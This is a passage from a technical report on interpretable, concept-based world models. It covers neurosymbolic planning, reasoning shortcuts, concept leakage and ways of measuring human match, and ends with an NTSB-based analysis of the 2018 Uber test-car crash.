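A more basic difference is that a "pure" feature matches one of the concepts that generated the data, and people may not use those concepts. Zhou and Klindt leave open whether real data has a true set of such concepts. Suppose the concepts that generated the drone's data were flame height, wind, slope and vegetation. An autoencoder with one feature for each would have a polysemanticity of zero but no feature for "safety zone", which depends on all four. A feature that matched the crew's term would count as mixed, although the crew would find it the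 easiest to use.

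## Planning in named concepts instead of unnamed vectors

In *Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models*, Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues (2026) name the concepts before training, whereas an autoencoder's features are named afterwards, if people have names for them at all. People first list concepts such as "agent", "wall" and "lava" and write the rules that connect them. A neural network then learns to recognize the concepts in images, and the planner works only with those concepts. The system therefore computes its plan from the same concepts a person reads, while an explanation built beside an opaque agent can give a reason the agent never used.

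### From an image to a plan

A Concept-Grounded World Model has two parts. The encoder, a neural network, takes an image of a grid and returns a truth value between 0 and 1 for every concept in every cell. The predictor calculates the values for the next step by applying rules to the current values and the chosen action. People supply all the rules, so training changes only the encoder.

The rules use temporal logic, which adds operators such as "next", "eventually" and "always" to ordinary logic. One of them describes a step to the right from the second cell of the first row:

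(agent at (1,2) and action "right" and no wall at (1,3)) → next: agent at (1,3)

This is a transition rule, which the predictor uses. A constraint is a formula that holds in every episode of the game, and it can turn the agent's movements into evidence about walls:

always: (agent at (1,2) and action "right" and next: agent at (1,2)) → wall at (1,3)

In words, if the agent tries to move right but stays where it is, the cell on its right is a wall. A third kind of formula, a specification such as "eventually, the agent is at the goal", is true of some episodes and false of others.

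Only the specifications are labelled. In the hardest game, each training episode has three labels: whether the agent reached the goal, whether it stepped on lava, and whether a door opened. An episode of 40 actions has 41 images with 810 truth values each, so the encoder must learn to fill in about 33,000 values from the rules, the list of actions and these three labels.

Training minimizes the sum of four terms. The specification loss compares the calculated truth value of each specification with its label. The constraint loss is zero when every constraint is completely true and grows as their truth values fall. The prediction loss compares the values that the rules predict for the next step with those the encoder computes from the next image. The entropy loss favours values near 0.5, and its weight shrinks to zero over the first half of training. It keeps the encoder from settling on wrong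 values near 0 or 1 before the other terms have had much effect.

To plan, the system encodes only the first image. It starts with 128 random plans, each giving every possible action a truth value at every step, and uses the rules to calculate where each plan would lead. It then adjusts the plans 300 times to make the goal formula, "eventually, the agent is at the goal", as true as possible. Changing the task only requires a different formula.

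### Why one side of an implication is blocked

The training method calculates the truth value of a constraint "if a then c" as 1 − a(1 − c), so either raising c or lowering a makes the constraint more true. Suppose a, the evidence that the agent tried to move and stayed put, is 0.9, and c, the value for a wall, is 0.2. The truth value is then 0.28. Raising c to 0.9 increases it to 0.91, which is the intended result. Leaving c at 0.2 and lowering a to 0.1 increases it to 0.92, but the encoder has then learned to overlook the agent. An encoder that never detects an agent satisfies every constraint of this form, even if it recognizes no walls.

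Andreoni and colleagues therefore block the gradient (the signal that training uses to adjust the network) on the "if" side of the constraint. The constraint can then change the value for the wall but not the value for the agent. When they removed the block, the average F1 score for all concepts in the hardest game fell from 1.00 to 0.25. Removing the entropy loss instead lowered it to 0.63. With blocking, whoever writes the constraints must also decide which concept is evidence for which.

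The method for computing "and" also affected the results. Multiplying the two truth values worked for training, whereas taking the smaller one failed with every amount of data. For planning, taking the smaller value worked better once the researchers added random noise. The system can switch between the two methods without changing any formula.

### Results in two games

In Ice Slider, the agent slides across an eight-by-eight grid until it hits a rock or the edge, and must stop on the goal. In Two Rooms, it must step on a button to open a door, then reach a goal in the other room. The hardest version adds lava, which ends the episode. The researchers trained each model on 50, 200, 800 and 3,200 episodes, with ten random seeds for each amount.

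The main baseline was LeWorldModel, which uses neural networks for both encoding and prediction. The researchers gave it several advantages. It received a reward signal for every image instead of a few labels per episode, trained for four times as many steps, and could observe the game again after every five actions. The table shows how many test problems each model solved after training on 3,200 episodes.

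| Test | Concept-Grounded World Model | LeWorldModel |
|---|---|---|
| Two Rooms with a door but no lava | 100% | 37.8% |
| Two Rooms with lava and a changed door | 94.9% | 7.2% |
| Ice Slider, up to 20 actions | 100% | 69.1% |
| Ice Slider, shortest possible plan | 100% | 3.6% |

Once the agent has pressed the button, the changed door opens or closes at every step, and it crushes an agent that is in the doorway when it closes. The researchers wrote new transition rules for the symbolic model but gave LeWorldModel neither rules nor new training data, so the test compares a model that had the correct information with one that did not. LeWorldModel had also solved only 37.8% of the problems with an ordinary door and no lava, so much of the gap probably isn't due to the change. Even so, people could update the symbolic model by rewriting two rules and keeping the same encoder, whereas a network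 that has learned how doors behave has no such rules to rewrite.

The last row of the table tests precision, because a single wasted move means failure at the shortest possible length. With up to 20 actions, LeWorldModel could recover from a wrong slide after its next observation of the game, and it reached the goal more than two-thirds of the time.

### Recognition and prediction

LeWorldModel's vectors encoded the concepts, so its failure had another cause. The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that calculates a weighted sum of the numbers in a vector, to read each concept from LeWorldModel's latent states. On single images of the hardest game, the probe reached an F1 score of 1.00, the same as the symbolic model's encoder.

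The difference appeared when the models predicted many steps ahead without new images, because LeWorldModel's small errors accumulate with every step and correct rules add none. After 40 steps, the probe's score for the agent and the door, the things that change during the game, was 0.86 when LeWorldModel was trained on 3,200 episodes and 0.57 when it was trained on 50. The symbolic model scored 1.00 and 0.98.

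Unlike the symbolic model, the probe needed labels giving the true value of every concept in every cell, for up to 300 episodes. LeWorldModel's score also depended on a change the researchers made, which gave it a separate vector for each cell of the grid. The original version, with one vector for the whole image, lost track of the agent within a few predicted steps.

However, having the rules was not enough to learn the concepts. NeSy-MM, another neurosymbolic model, received the same concepts, rules and labels, but its F1 score in the hardest game was only 0.78. The training method of Andreoni and colleagues therefore explains part of their model's success.

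In these games, the named description was better by every measure. It matched the human concepts perfectly, produced fewer errors and took less space, with 810 truth values per image against LeWorldModel's 4,320 numbers. But people first had to write 22 lines of rules that described the game completely. The games are also deterministic, everything relevant is visible, and the encoder can classify each cell from its own eight-by-eight block of pixels. A fire crew, by contrast, has no complete set of rules for how a fire spreads, and smoke can cover many cells at once.

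Andreoni and colleagues acknowledge these assumptions and suggest learning missing rules from data, but warn that weaker rules may allow more wrongly grounded concepts. They chose their planning method with such extensions in mind, since it could handle a mixture of symbols and continuous numbers. However, the method sometimes hurt performance in the games. In the hardest version of Two Rooms, the system failed on 3.7% of problems, mostly those that needed long plans, even though its concepts and rules were correct. An exhaustive search using the same rules would have found a plan every time.

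### Symbols from a robot's own skills

When nobody knows which concepts a robot will need, its skills can determine them. *From Skills to Symbols* (Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez, 2018) begins with a robot that already has skills such as opening a cupboard. Each skill has a set of situations in which it can start and a set in which it can end. One skill can reliably follow another only if it can start in every situation in which the other can end. A planner therefore needs to know only these sets, so each set becomes a symbol.

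For skills whose outcomes are certain, Konidaris and colleagues prove that such a vocabulary is necessary and sufficient for judging whether any sequence of skills will work. The vocabulary therefore has zero distortion if misjudging a plan is the only error that counts. The proof assumes that the robot knows the sets exactly, but a real robot has to estimate them.

Their robot had to move a bottle between a cooler and a cupboard. It could not open the cupboard with the bottle in its gripper. A light inside the cupboard also blinded its sensors, and the open door blocked the light switch. The robot learned from 167 uses of its skills and found plans in about five milliseconds. In one plan, it switched off the light and opened the cupboard before going back to the cooler for the bottle. Recognizing the current situation was much slower, because aligning the depth images could take 45 seconds.

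The symbols had numbers instead of names, so the researchers interpreted them afterwards from pictures of the situations each one covered. "Symbol5" clearly meant that the cupboard was open. "Symbol3" stood for a resting position of the arms. It could be read as "not holding anything" only because every skill ended in that position unless the robot was carrying the bottle. There was no symbol for "the bottle is in the cupboard", because a bottle that was in neither the cooler nor the gripper had to be there. This saved a symbol, but if someone took the bottle away, the robot would wrongly conclude that it was in the cupboard.

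The learned rules also contained errors. According to one, driving to the cupboard had a 4% chance of flipping the light switch. This error arose because compression had distorted a single recording. Anyone who knows what the symbols mean can see the rule is wrong, whereas the same mistake would be hard to find in a latent vector.

The robot needed little data partly because people had programmed its skills, attached printed markers to the objects and chosen which actions it should practise. *Synthesizing Evolving Symbolic Representations for Autonomous Systems* (Sartor, Oddi and colleagues, 2024) presents an agent that discovers its own skills and keeps updating the symbols it derives from them. This agent requires less preparation by people, but they may have to reinterpret the symbols after each update.

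### What discrete symbols cost in centimetres

*Bilevel Planning with Learned Symbolic Abstractions from Interaction Data* (Dogangun, Kilic and colleagues, 2026) measured how much accuracy is lost by making a robot's description discrete. A simulated arm picked up and placed blocks at random, producing 160,000 examples. A neural network learned to predict how each action would move the blocks, and training pushed some of its internal values towards 0 or 1 so that they could serve as symbols. Its average error was 3.34 centimetres, compared with 2.01 centimetres for a network with the same structure but continuous internal values. The difference matters in a task where every block has to end up within five centimetres of its target.

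Dogangun and colleagues therefore use both networks. A symbolic planner proposes plans, and the continuous network predicts where the blocks would end up under each one. If it predicts that none of them would bring the blocks close enough to the goal, the system searches for a plan with the continuous network alone. Proposed plans that passed this check succeeded 94.2% of the time.

The symbolic planner solved about 60% of the problems by itself, roughly 155 times faster than continuous search, but these were the easier problems. Over all problems, the combined system was only 1.2 to 1.8 times as fast as continuous search, depending on the number of blocks. Its success rate was similar to that of continuous search because a more accurate model corrected the symbols' mistakes. The symbols had no names, and the experiments did not test whether people could understand them.

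### Predicates invented after a wrong prediction

An agent can also begin with a few predicates supplied by people and add others when its predictions fail. In *Continual Learning and Refinement of Causal Models through Dynamic Predicate Invention* (Crespo-Fernández, Ray and colleagues, 2026), an agent predicts what each of its actions will change. It constructs new rules to explain changes that no rule predicted, and deletes rules that predicted changes that did not happen. The researchers supply the basic predicates and several templates for combining them, and the agent invents a numbered predicate whenever a rule needs a combination that has no symbol yet.

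In a game with lava, Crespo-Fernández and colleagues' agent invented the predicates "p2" and "p5", which they interpret as "moving" and "moving into lava". The agent used "p2" in its rules for both movement and death. It reached the goal in its second episode, while PPO, a standard neural method for learning from rewards, first did so in episode 129. The researchers concede that a logic-based learner should win in such a simple grid world. Their agent also had hand-designed predicates for the game, so the episode count understates the total effort.

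After 23 steps, the agent had 43 rules, of which 28 defined invented predicates, and its prediction errors had fallen to zero. Zero errors means only that nothing in the game had contradicted the remaining rules yet. The evidence that the invented predicates match concepts people use is even weaker, because the researchers illustrated a selection of them with human labels but did not measure how many of the 28 matched. A reader can at least check each invented predicate by tracing it back to the basic ones in its definition, which is easier than checking a set of pictures.

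*Recover, Discover, Plan* (2026) applies a similar idea to robots that learn from their failures. Its method keeps a new predicate only if it is useful for planning and a classifier can recognize it accurately enough. A predicate can meet both conditions without matching any human concept. The method also requires the robot to fail before it can learn, but a firefighting drone should not have to fly into a fire to learn what an active fire front is.

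### Physical quantities instead of categories

A robot needs to know a book's exact position to grasp it. Quartey points out that the predicate "on the table" does not specify that position. People can also understand a position given in centimetres.

Peper, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models*, call for latent states that correspond to such quantities. They define a world model as physically interpretable if some function v converts its latent state z into the physical variables and

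v(dyn(z)) = dyn_phys(v(z))

Here dyn is the model's prediction of the next state and dyn_phys is the true physics. For example, predicting the next state and then reading off the speed must give the same answer as reading off the current speed and applying the laws of motion to it.

Physical quantities can match human concepts very closely, because people agree on what a metre per second is and can measure speed with an instrument. Some categories are still needed, though. For example, two of the eight state variables in Lunar Lander, one of the paper's two simulated tasks, record only whether each leg is touching the ground.

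Imposing physical meaning often improved predictions. Peper and colleagues reduced the error in both tasks by processing physical variables separately from visual details. Training the model to match a shift in the image with a corresponding shift in its latent state also helped, though less in the simpler task of balancing a pole on a cart.

Following another of their principles, they replaced the network that draws the predicted image with three smaller ones, each drawing part of it, to make the model easier to verify. In Lunar Lander, this removed 78% of the network's parameters but increased the image error by 63%. For the pole, it removed 28% of the parameters and increased the error by 81%, although the images still looked nearly the same. Splitting the picture may not be the only cause of the larger errors, because the smaller networks also received exact physical states instead of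 the usual latent vectors. For instance, the lander's eight variables do not describe the terrain.

Such models can need a lot of data. In *Physically Interpretable World Models via Weakly Supervised Representation Learning*, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2024) trained theirs on 60,000 recordings for each of three tasks. The labels could be imprecise. Each was a set of samples from a range around the true value, like the uncertain estimates from GPS or radar. They also supplied the form of the physical equations, and the model learned unknown constants, such as a pole's mass.

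Discrete values did not always increase error in Mao and colleagues' experiments. Their most accurate design for predicting a small racing car's path first compressed each image into discrete codes, then estimated continuous physical quantities from them. The researchers think the codes filtered out visual noise. Discrete codes made predictions worse in a one-stage design, where the physical values themselves were restricted to points on a fixed grid.

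A continuous quantity also has to become a category eventually before people can act on it. Suppose a clearing counts as a safety zone for flames up to 25 feet high, and a drone estimates the flames at 24 feet, with a possible error of two feet. The label "safety zone" alone wouldn't show how close the estimate is to the limit. Keeping the number lets the drone warn the crew that it is close, but the crew still has to decide whether to stay.

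## When a symbol's name and its learned meaning come apart

Andreoni and colleagues could confirm that their network recognized walls and lava because the game records the true contents of every cell. Camera images of a road or a fire come with no such record. A network trained on them can satisfy every rule and give the right answers even though its concepts don't mean what their names suggest, a failure called a reasoning shortcut. For example, using the word "pedestrian" in a rule does not guarantee that a network learns the word's usual meaning from images. Yang (2026), in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, describes the representations in symbolic systems as "human-understandable by construction", which applies to rules that people write but not necessarily to concepts that a network learns.

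### Swapping pedestrians and red lights

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a self-driving car that must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. A neural network labels each camera image with the concepts present, and a fixed rule converts those labels into "stop" or "go". The training data gives only the correct action for each image. The network could therefore learn to output "red light" for a pedestrian and "pedestrian" for a red light. Because the rule treats the two concepts alike, the car would still act correctly on every image, and training would not correct the swapped labels.

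Now suppose engineers reuse the network in an ambulance, which in an emergency may pass a red light if no pedestrian is present.

| On the road | Network reports | Car | Ambulance | Ambulance should |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | Go | Go | Go |
| Red light | Pedestrian | Stop | Stop | Go |
| Pedestrian | Red light | Stop | **Go** | Stop |
| Both | Both | Stop | Stop | Stop |

The ambulance waits at empty crossings and drives at pedestrians. A shield like Speranzon's, which blocks actions whose preconditions are false, would not prevent this because it would check the same mislabeled predicate.

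Before anyone changes the rule, the car's actions are right, but its explanations are already wrong. It would say that it stopped for a red light when it stopped for a person. In their introduction to the subject, *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026) accept that shortcuts do no harm when people only need accurate answers that obey the rules. The shortcuts matter when someone reads the concepts or uses them for another purpose.

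### Counting the shortcuts

The introduction also gives a formal definition. Let g be the true combination of concepts in a scene, α(g) the combination the network reports, and β the rule that turns a combination into an action. The mapping α is a shortcut if it differs from the truth for at least one combination and

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data

The number of shortcuts is the number of mappings that satisfy this equation, minus one for the correct mapping. This count includes only mappings that always give the same output for the same scene, but networks can also learn mixtures of them.

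In the driving example there are four combinations. Only "neither" leads to "go", so the network must report it correctly. The other three all lead to "stop", so for each one the network can report any of the three. That allows 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 mappings, of which 26 are shortcuts. If no training image shows a pedestrian and a red light together, the network can report any of the four for that combination, and the number of shortcuts rises to 35.

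The count falls to zero if one part of the network receives only the image regions showing traffic lights and another receives only those showing people, because neither part's output can then depend on the other's input. Engineers would first have to locate the lights and people in each image, which requires extra labels or an object detector that makes its own mistakes.

Three true-or-false concepts already allow about 16.8 million mappings, too many to check by hand, so researchers use software to estimate how many are valid. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) instead examines whether the rules allow exactly one mapping, and traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. The rule "red light or pedestrian" stays the same when the two concepts are swapped, so the network can swap them too. Other shortcuts can remain even when such swaps are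 ruled out. In clock arithmetic, for example, all the values can sometimes shift together without breaking the rules.

### How large is the gap in practice?

These counts measure only what training permits. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues tested what networks actually learn by training them on pairs of handwritten digits, giving them only the sum of each pair. Among the networks that learned the task almost perfectly, 83% to 100% had learned a shortcut, depending on the method, even though the data contained every combination of digits. The figure was 100% for Logic Tensor Networks, the method Strader and colleagues used for their robot map.

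Processing each digit separately eliminated the shortcuts, but it did not help when the training data contained only 16 of the 100 possible digit pairs. In that case, F1 scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, were between 85 and 99 for the sums but below 1 for the digits.

The researchers also used BDD-OIA, a set of real driving images labelled with 21 true-or-false concepts and four actions, such as stopping or turning left. Their main system, DeepProbLog, guarantees that its actions obey the given rules. The table shows average F1 scores for DeepProbLog and for a system that uses no rules.

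| System | Actions | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Rules, action labels only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Rules, action labels and entropy penalty | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| Rules, action and concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| No rules, named and unnamed concepts | 70.8 | 62.1 |

The entropy penalty encourages the network to use both values of every concept. It improved the concepts without making the actions worse, but the concepts were still much worse than those learned with concept labels.

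The gap between 71.4 and 39.4 overstates the effect of shortcuts, because even networks trained with concept labels reached only 60.5. Some concepts are probably hard to see, and the labels for concepts involved in left turns were often wrong. The 21 points gained by adding concept labels are a better estimate of the effect. Adding the labels also lowered the action score by 3.2 points, so in this experiment a closer match to human concepts came with slightly higher distortion.

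The system in the last row did well on both measures. It learned unnamed concepts in addition to the 21 named ones and calculated its actions from a weighted sum of them all. The unnamed concepts may have supplied information that the named ones lacked, but a person who reads only the named concepts sees only part of what determines each action.

### Extra information in a concept's score

Unnamed information can also enter through the named concepts. A concept bottleneck model predicts named concepts from an image and computes its answer only from those, usually as a weighted sum. Developers often train it with labels for the concepts, which makes a swap unlikely. But the model usually gives each concept a score between 0 and 1, which can carry information unrelated to the concept's name. Researchers call this concept leakage.

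*Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, by Marconato, Passerini and Teso, describes a network that learns to output concept scores for the shape and size of a white figure that always appears in the center of the image. A second classifier then receives only these scores for figures near the edges, and has to say whether each figure is closer to the top right or the bottom left corner. Shape and size should not help, yet in experiments the classifier did better than chance. The paper measures this leakage by how much better the best possible predictor does with the concept scores than without them, on a question the concepts should not help to answer.

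The patch of ground from the first section shows how a leak can improve the drone's decisions. Bare, grassy, smouldering and flaming ground are equally likely, and the drone has one named concept, "burning". It must decide whether to call a helicopter, which only flaming patches need. If "burning" can only be true or false, the drone cannot tell flaming patches from smouldering ones, so it is wrong about a quarter of all patches.

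Suppose the drone instead uses a score, and training rewards it for both recognizing fire and making good decisions about when to call the helicopter. It could learn to give flaming patches 0.9, smouldering ones 0.7 and all others 0.1. The score still gives the correct value for "burning" every time when rounded to true or false. But the drone can now also make every helicopter decision correctly by calling whenever the score exceeds 0.8.

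| Description | Bits per patch | Wrong about helicopter |
|---|---|---|
| "Burning", true or false | 1 | 25% |
| "Burning", score of 0.1, 0.7 or 0.9 | 1.5 | 0% |
| "Burning" and "flaming", true or false | 1.5 | 0% |

The score now acts as a code with three symbols but only one name. Among burning patches, you can determine from the score whether there are flames, but not from the word "burning". This leaks one bit per burning patch, or half a bit averaged over all patches, which equals the increase in the rate.

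A crew member would naturally read 0.7 as "probably burning", but it means "certainly smouldering". If the crew member walks over, sees embers and corrects the score to 1, the drone calls a helicopter. The leak has lowered distortion but worsened the human match, and an accuracy test for "burning" would not reveal it. Adding "flaming" as a second named concept would achieve the same accuracy at the same rate, but someone would first have to realize that the drone needs it.

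Marconato, Passerini and Teso argue that a concept leaks because its score depends on something besides the concept, and that a continuous score without this dependence would be harmless. They disagree with some researchers who blame leakage on using continuous scores for concepts that are either true or false. In the drone's case, the range of scores made the leak possible, and the reward for helicopter decisions led the network to use it.

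Leakage can even make a model seem easier to correct. Some models represent each concept with two vectors, one for "true" and one for "false", and a person corrects the model by choosing the right one. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) reports that on two of five datasets, the vector for the correct value contained more information about the final answer than the vector for the wrong value. This may help explain why such models often respond well to corrections, since choosing the correct vector also adds information about the answer.

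### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy for shortcuts is to label the concepts. In the worst case, ruling out every shortcut requires labels for every combination of concepts, and 21 true-or-false concepts have about 2.1 million combinations. Large pretrained models can produce labels cheaply but sometimes get basic visual concepts wrong. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* describes a method that needs only a few labelled examples of each concept. The method prevented shortcuts in tests with digits and simple shapes, but not on the driving data. Even with correct concepts, a model that also learns its decision rule, such as a concept bottleneck model, may learn the wrong rule.

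Training a network on several tasks can greatly improve how well its concepts match their intended meanings, even without concept labels. In another digit experiment by Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, networks trained only on sums had an F1 score of 0 for the digits, while those trained on both sums and products scored at least 98.

The same approach works in the driving example. If the network trains on the ambulance's correct actions as well as the car's, it can no longer confuse a lone pedestrian with a lone red light, because the ambulance stops for the pedestrian but not for the red light. Only "pedestrian" and "both" still require the same actions from both vehicles. That leaves 2 × 2 = 4 valid mappings, one of which is correct, so the number of shortcuts falls from 26 to 3. All three recognize every pedestrian and can be wrong only about whether there is also a red light, which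 doesn't change what either vehicle should do when a pedestrian is present.

But someone has to think of the ambulance before training and collect the correct actions for it. A poorly chosen second task may also leave harmful shortcuts in place. For example, learning both the sum of two digits and which one is larger does not always identify the digits.

Restricting concepts to true or false limits leakage, because each concept can carry at most one bit. The drone would lose its hidden third symbol and again be wrong about a quarter of patches. The restriction does not prevent swaps, because a network can still label a pedestrian as a red light with full confidence.

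If none of this is feasible, a model can at least report which of its concepts are unreliable. Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024), in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*, train several networks on the same task and encourage them to find different shortcuts. One network might label both pedestrians and red lights "red light", while another labels both "pedestrian". Averaging their predictions for an image of a pedestrian gives each concept a probability of 50%. The networks agree about green lights, so a user can see which concepts to trust.

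A single network cannot easily represent this kind of uncertainty, because most neuro-symbolic systems treat concepts as independent given the image. If such a network gave "pedestrian" and "red light" a probability of 50% each, it would also imply a 25% chance that neither is present and that "go" is therefore correct. A group of networks avoids this because each one rules out the case where there is no reason to stop. Groups of five to ten have been enough in practice, although developers have to train and run every network. NeSyDM, a 2026 method described in the introduction, uses only one network, which fills in the concepts step by step, and its uncertainty estimates were at least as good.

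Knowing about a shortcut does not remove it. An ambulance that estimates a 50% chance of a pedestrian at every red light would have to stop at all of them, so the emergency rule would not help it. People can use the uncertainty to decide which concepts to label first, which reduced the number of labels needed in experiments. But keeping the uncertainty conflicts with the remedy for leakage, because rounding 50% to true or false hides it.

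### Defining human match

Marconato, Passerini and Teso define alignment between a machine's concepts and a person's by imagining that the person has a knob for each of their own concepts and can watch the machine's scores. The machine's concepts are aligned if each score satisfies

m = μ(h, noise)

where m is the machine's score, h is a single human concept, and μ is a function that, on average, always rises or always falls as h increases. The score must therefore respond to only one knob, and turning that knob further must keep moving it in the same direction. The person can then work out which score corresponds to which concept and give it the right name.

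The drone's leaky score fails this test because it moves when a patch changes from smouldering to flaming, even though "burning" stays true. The network that swapped pedestrians and red lights passes because each of its scores responds to exactly one knob. A person who tried the knobs would exchange the two names. Renaming cannot repair a network that reports "red light" for both pedestrians and red lights, because that network no longer distinguishes them. In this report, human match is stricter than alignment because it also requires the symbol's existing name to be right.

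The definition uses the person's concepts as its standard, not the factors that produced the image. Most people judge whether an apple is ripe by its redness, without knowing the biological processes behind it. By the same standard, "safety zone" can be a good concept even though it mixes several physical factors.

People also link concepts to one another. Someone who knows that hot metal glows expects its color to change with its temperature. A machine could have accurate scores for both temperature and color but no link between them in its world model. It would describe the metal's current state correctly but wrongly predict that heating the metal leaves its color unchanged. A full test of whether a machine's concepts match people's would therefore compare predictions as well as labels.

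### How to measure it

The simplest measure is agreement with labels from the people who will use the concept. For the swapped network, "pedestrian" would match those labels in only two of the four driving situations. Agreement is necessary but not sufficient, because the drone's leaky score would reach 100% agreement.

*GlanceNets* (2022) proposed a stronger test that tries to predict each human concept from a weighted sum of the machine's scores and checks whether each score helps predict only one concept. The test can miss a score that rises steadily with its concept but not in a straight line. Marconato, Passerini and Teso prefer to test the two parts of their definition separately, by changing one human concept at a time and recording which scores change and by how much. They knew of no measure suited to concepts that influence one another, as wind and flame height do.

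For the drone, engineers could ask the crew to label a varied set of patches, including rare combinations such as smoke without flames. They could then change one property at a time in a simulator and measure how many bits of information each score carries beyond the concept it is named for. Matching the scores to the crew's concepts takes about one controlled change per concept if the scores are aligned, but otherwise the number of examples needed can double with each added concept.

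Even without labels, engineers can train several networks and compare their concepts. This reveals a problem when the concepts differ, but it can miss one if all the networks have learned the same shortcut.

These tests cover only concepts on the list. GlanceNets are also designed to detect images that contain a concept absent from their training and to withhold a prediction. A car would need to do the same when it encounters a road user that fits none of its categories.

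## The 2018 Uber test-car death: a person who fitted no category

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. Its software gave her several labels, none of them "pedestrian", and did not predict that she would walk into the car's lane. The main account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

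The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system. It was travelling at about 44 mph in the right-hand lane of a lit road, on a route that Uber had mapped in advance. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if the software failed.

### From detection to impact

The software labelled each object it tracked as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, it used the label to assign the object a goal, such as driving along its lane. It then combined this goal with the object's past positions to predict a path. The table shows how the software interpreted Herzberg, who was walking from the car's left to its right.

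| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | In the car's path? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | No |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | No |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | No |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | No |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Stationary or along the next lane | No |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | No |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | No |
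| 1.5 | Other | Stationary | Partly |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane | Yes |

The software did not detect an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact. It then did not brake for one second, a delay Uber had built in in case the alarm was false. With 0.2 seconds left, it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

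### How a label spoiled the prediction

A rough calculation from the road's dimensions shows that the sensors had measured enough to predict the collision. Herzberg was about 10 feet from the median when she was first detected. By 3.9 seconds before impact, she had crossed the turn lanes and just entered the lane next to the car's, about 20 feet from the median, so she was walking at nearly 6 feet per second. At that speed, she would cross this 13.6-foot-wide lane and reach the car's lane about 1.6 seconds before impact. In fact, she was partly in the car's lane at 1.5 seconds.

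This calculation needs only her positions, but the software's prediction also depended on her label. The label changed repeatedly, and each time the software ignored all her earlier positions. It couldn't calculate a speed from a single position, so it predicted that she would stay where she was. If the label lasted until the next measurement, the software combined her very short track with the goal it assigned to that label. For a vehicle or a bicycle, that goal was to travel along the lane, so the predicted path ran parallel to the car's. Neither prediction put her in front of the car.

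At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software correctly placed an unknown object partly in the car's lane, assumed it was stationary, and planned to steer around it to the right. That would be a sensible way to avoid a fallen box, but Herzberg was walking to the right, and within 0.3 seconds the plan had become impossible.

A better prediction would have left enough time to stop. The car was about 243 feet from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the crash. Even with Uber's limits on how hard the software could brake and how quickly it could increase the braking, the car needed only about 140 feet to stop, so it could have started braking as late as a little more than two seconds before impact.

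The software therefore lost information in two ways. The label "bicycle" did not distinguish a person pushing a bicycle across the road from someone riding one along the road. Each time the label changed, the software also stopped using the recorded sequence of positions, which did distinguish the two.

### A traffic rule as a forecast

The software had a "pedestrian" label, but it gave pedestrians an explicit goal only near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it had to use a person's observed speed and direction to predict that they would cross, and it could do this only if it kept labelling them as a pedestrian. Herzberg was about 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk.

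This design matches Arizona law, which forbids crossing between two junctions with traffic lights except at a marked crosswalk. The NTSB does not report whether Uber's engineers had the law in mind. Either way, the system's forecast of where people would cross relied partly on a rule about where they should. Speranzon and colleagues had described how missions and procedures shape symbols from the top down, and here that influence left out a common and dangerous event, people crossing outside a crosswalk. The design also reflected only part of the law, since Arizona requires drivers to take care not to hit pedestrians on any roadway.

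Uber's staff knew that people jaywalk, but the company's software had no goal corresponding to "jaywalking pedestrian". Operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers, and their training included motorized dummies that simulated them. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

The NTSB gives two explanations of why the software never applied the "pedestrian" label. In one passage, it cites the lack of a crosswalk. In another, it cites the general difficulty of identifying objects, and says the software could identify pedestrians but did not assign them a goal of jaywalking. The second explanation fits the rest of the NTSB's description better, because in this design crosswalks affected the goals the software assigned, not the labels. The woman was walking beside a bicycle, which may also have made her harder to classify.

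### The other causes

Labels are only part of the explanation for Herzberg's death. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The operator, whose phone was streaming a television show, looked down from about six seconds before impact until one second before. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond.

The NTSB also listed contributing factors. Uber had poor procedures for assessing risk, supervised its operators badly and did too little to keep them alert. The NTSB traced these failings to a weak safety culture. Arizona had not overseen the testing adequately. Herzberg had crossed outside a crosswalk, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgment.

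Green criticizes this ranking in *Death By Uber 4*. Green argues that if repeated uneventful trips inevitably reduce vigilance, it is inexplicable to name the operator as the probable cause and Uber only as a contributor. The NTSB's findings give this some support. The operator had completed the route 73 times, and the NTSB notes that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. Uber had removed the second operator from its test cars about five months before the crash, and it rarely reviewed the video its cameras recorded of the remaining operators. The operator still chose to watch a show, against company policy, but Uber had made such a lapse more likely and more dangerous.

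The software also responded badly to emergencies. If the braking it allowed could not prevent a collision, it would not brake hard to make the collision less severe. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The built-in system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact, avoiding the collision in 17 of them and slowing the car to below 10 mph in the other three.

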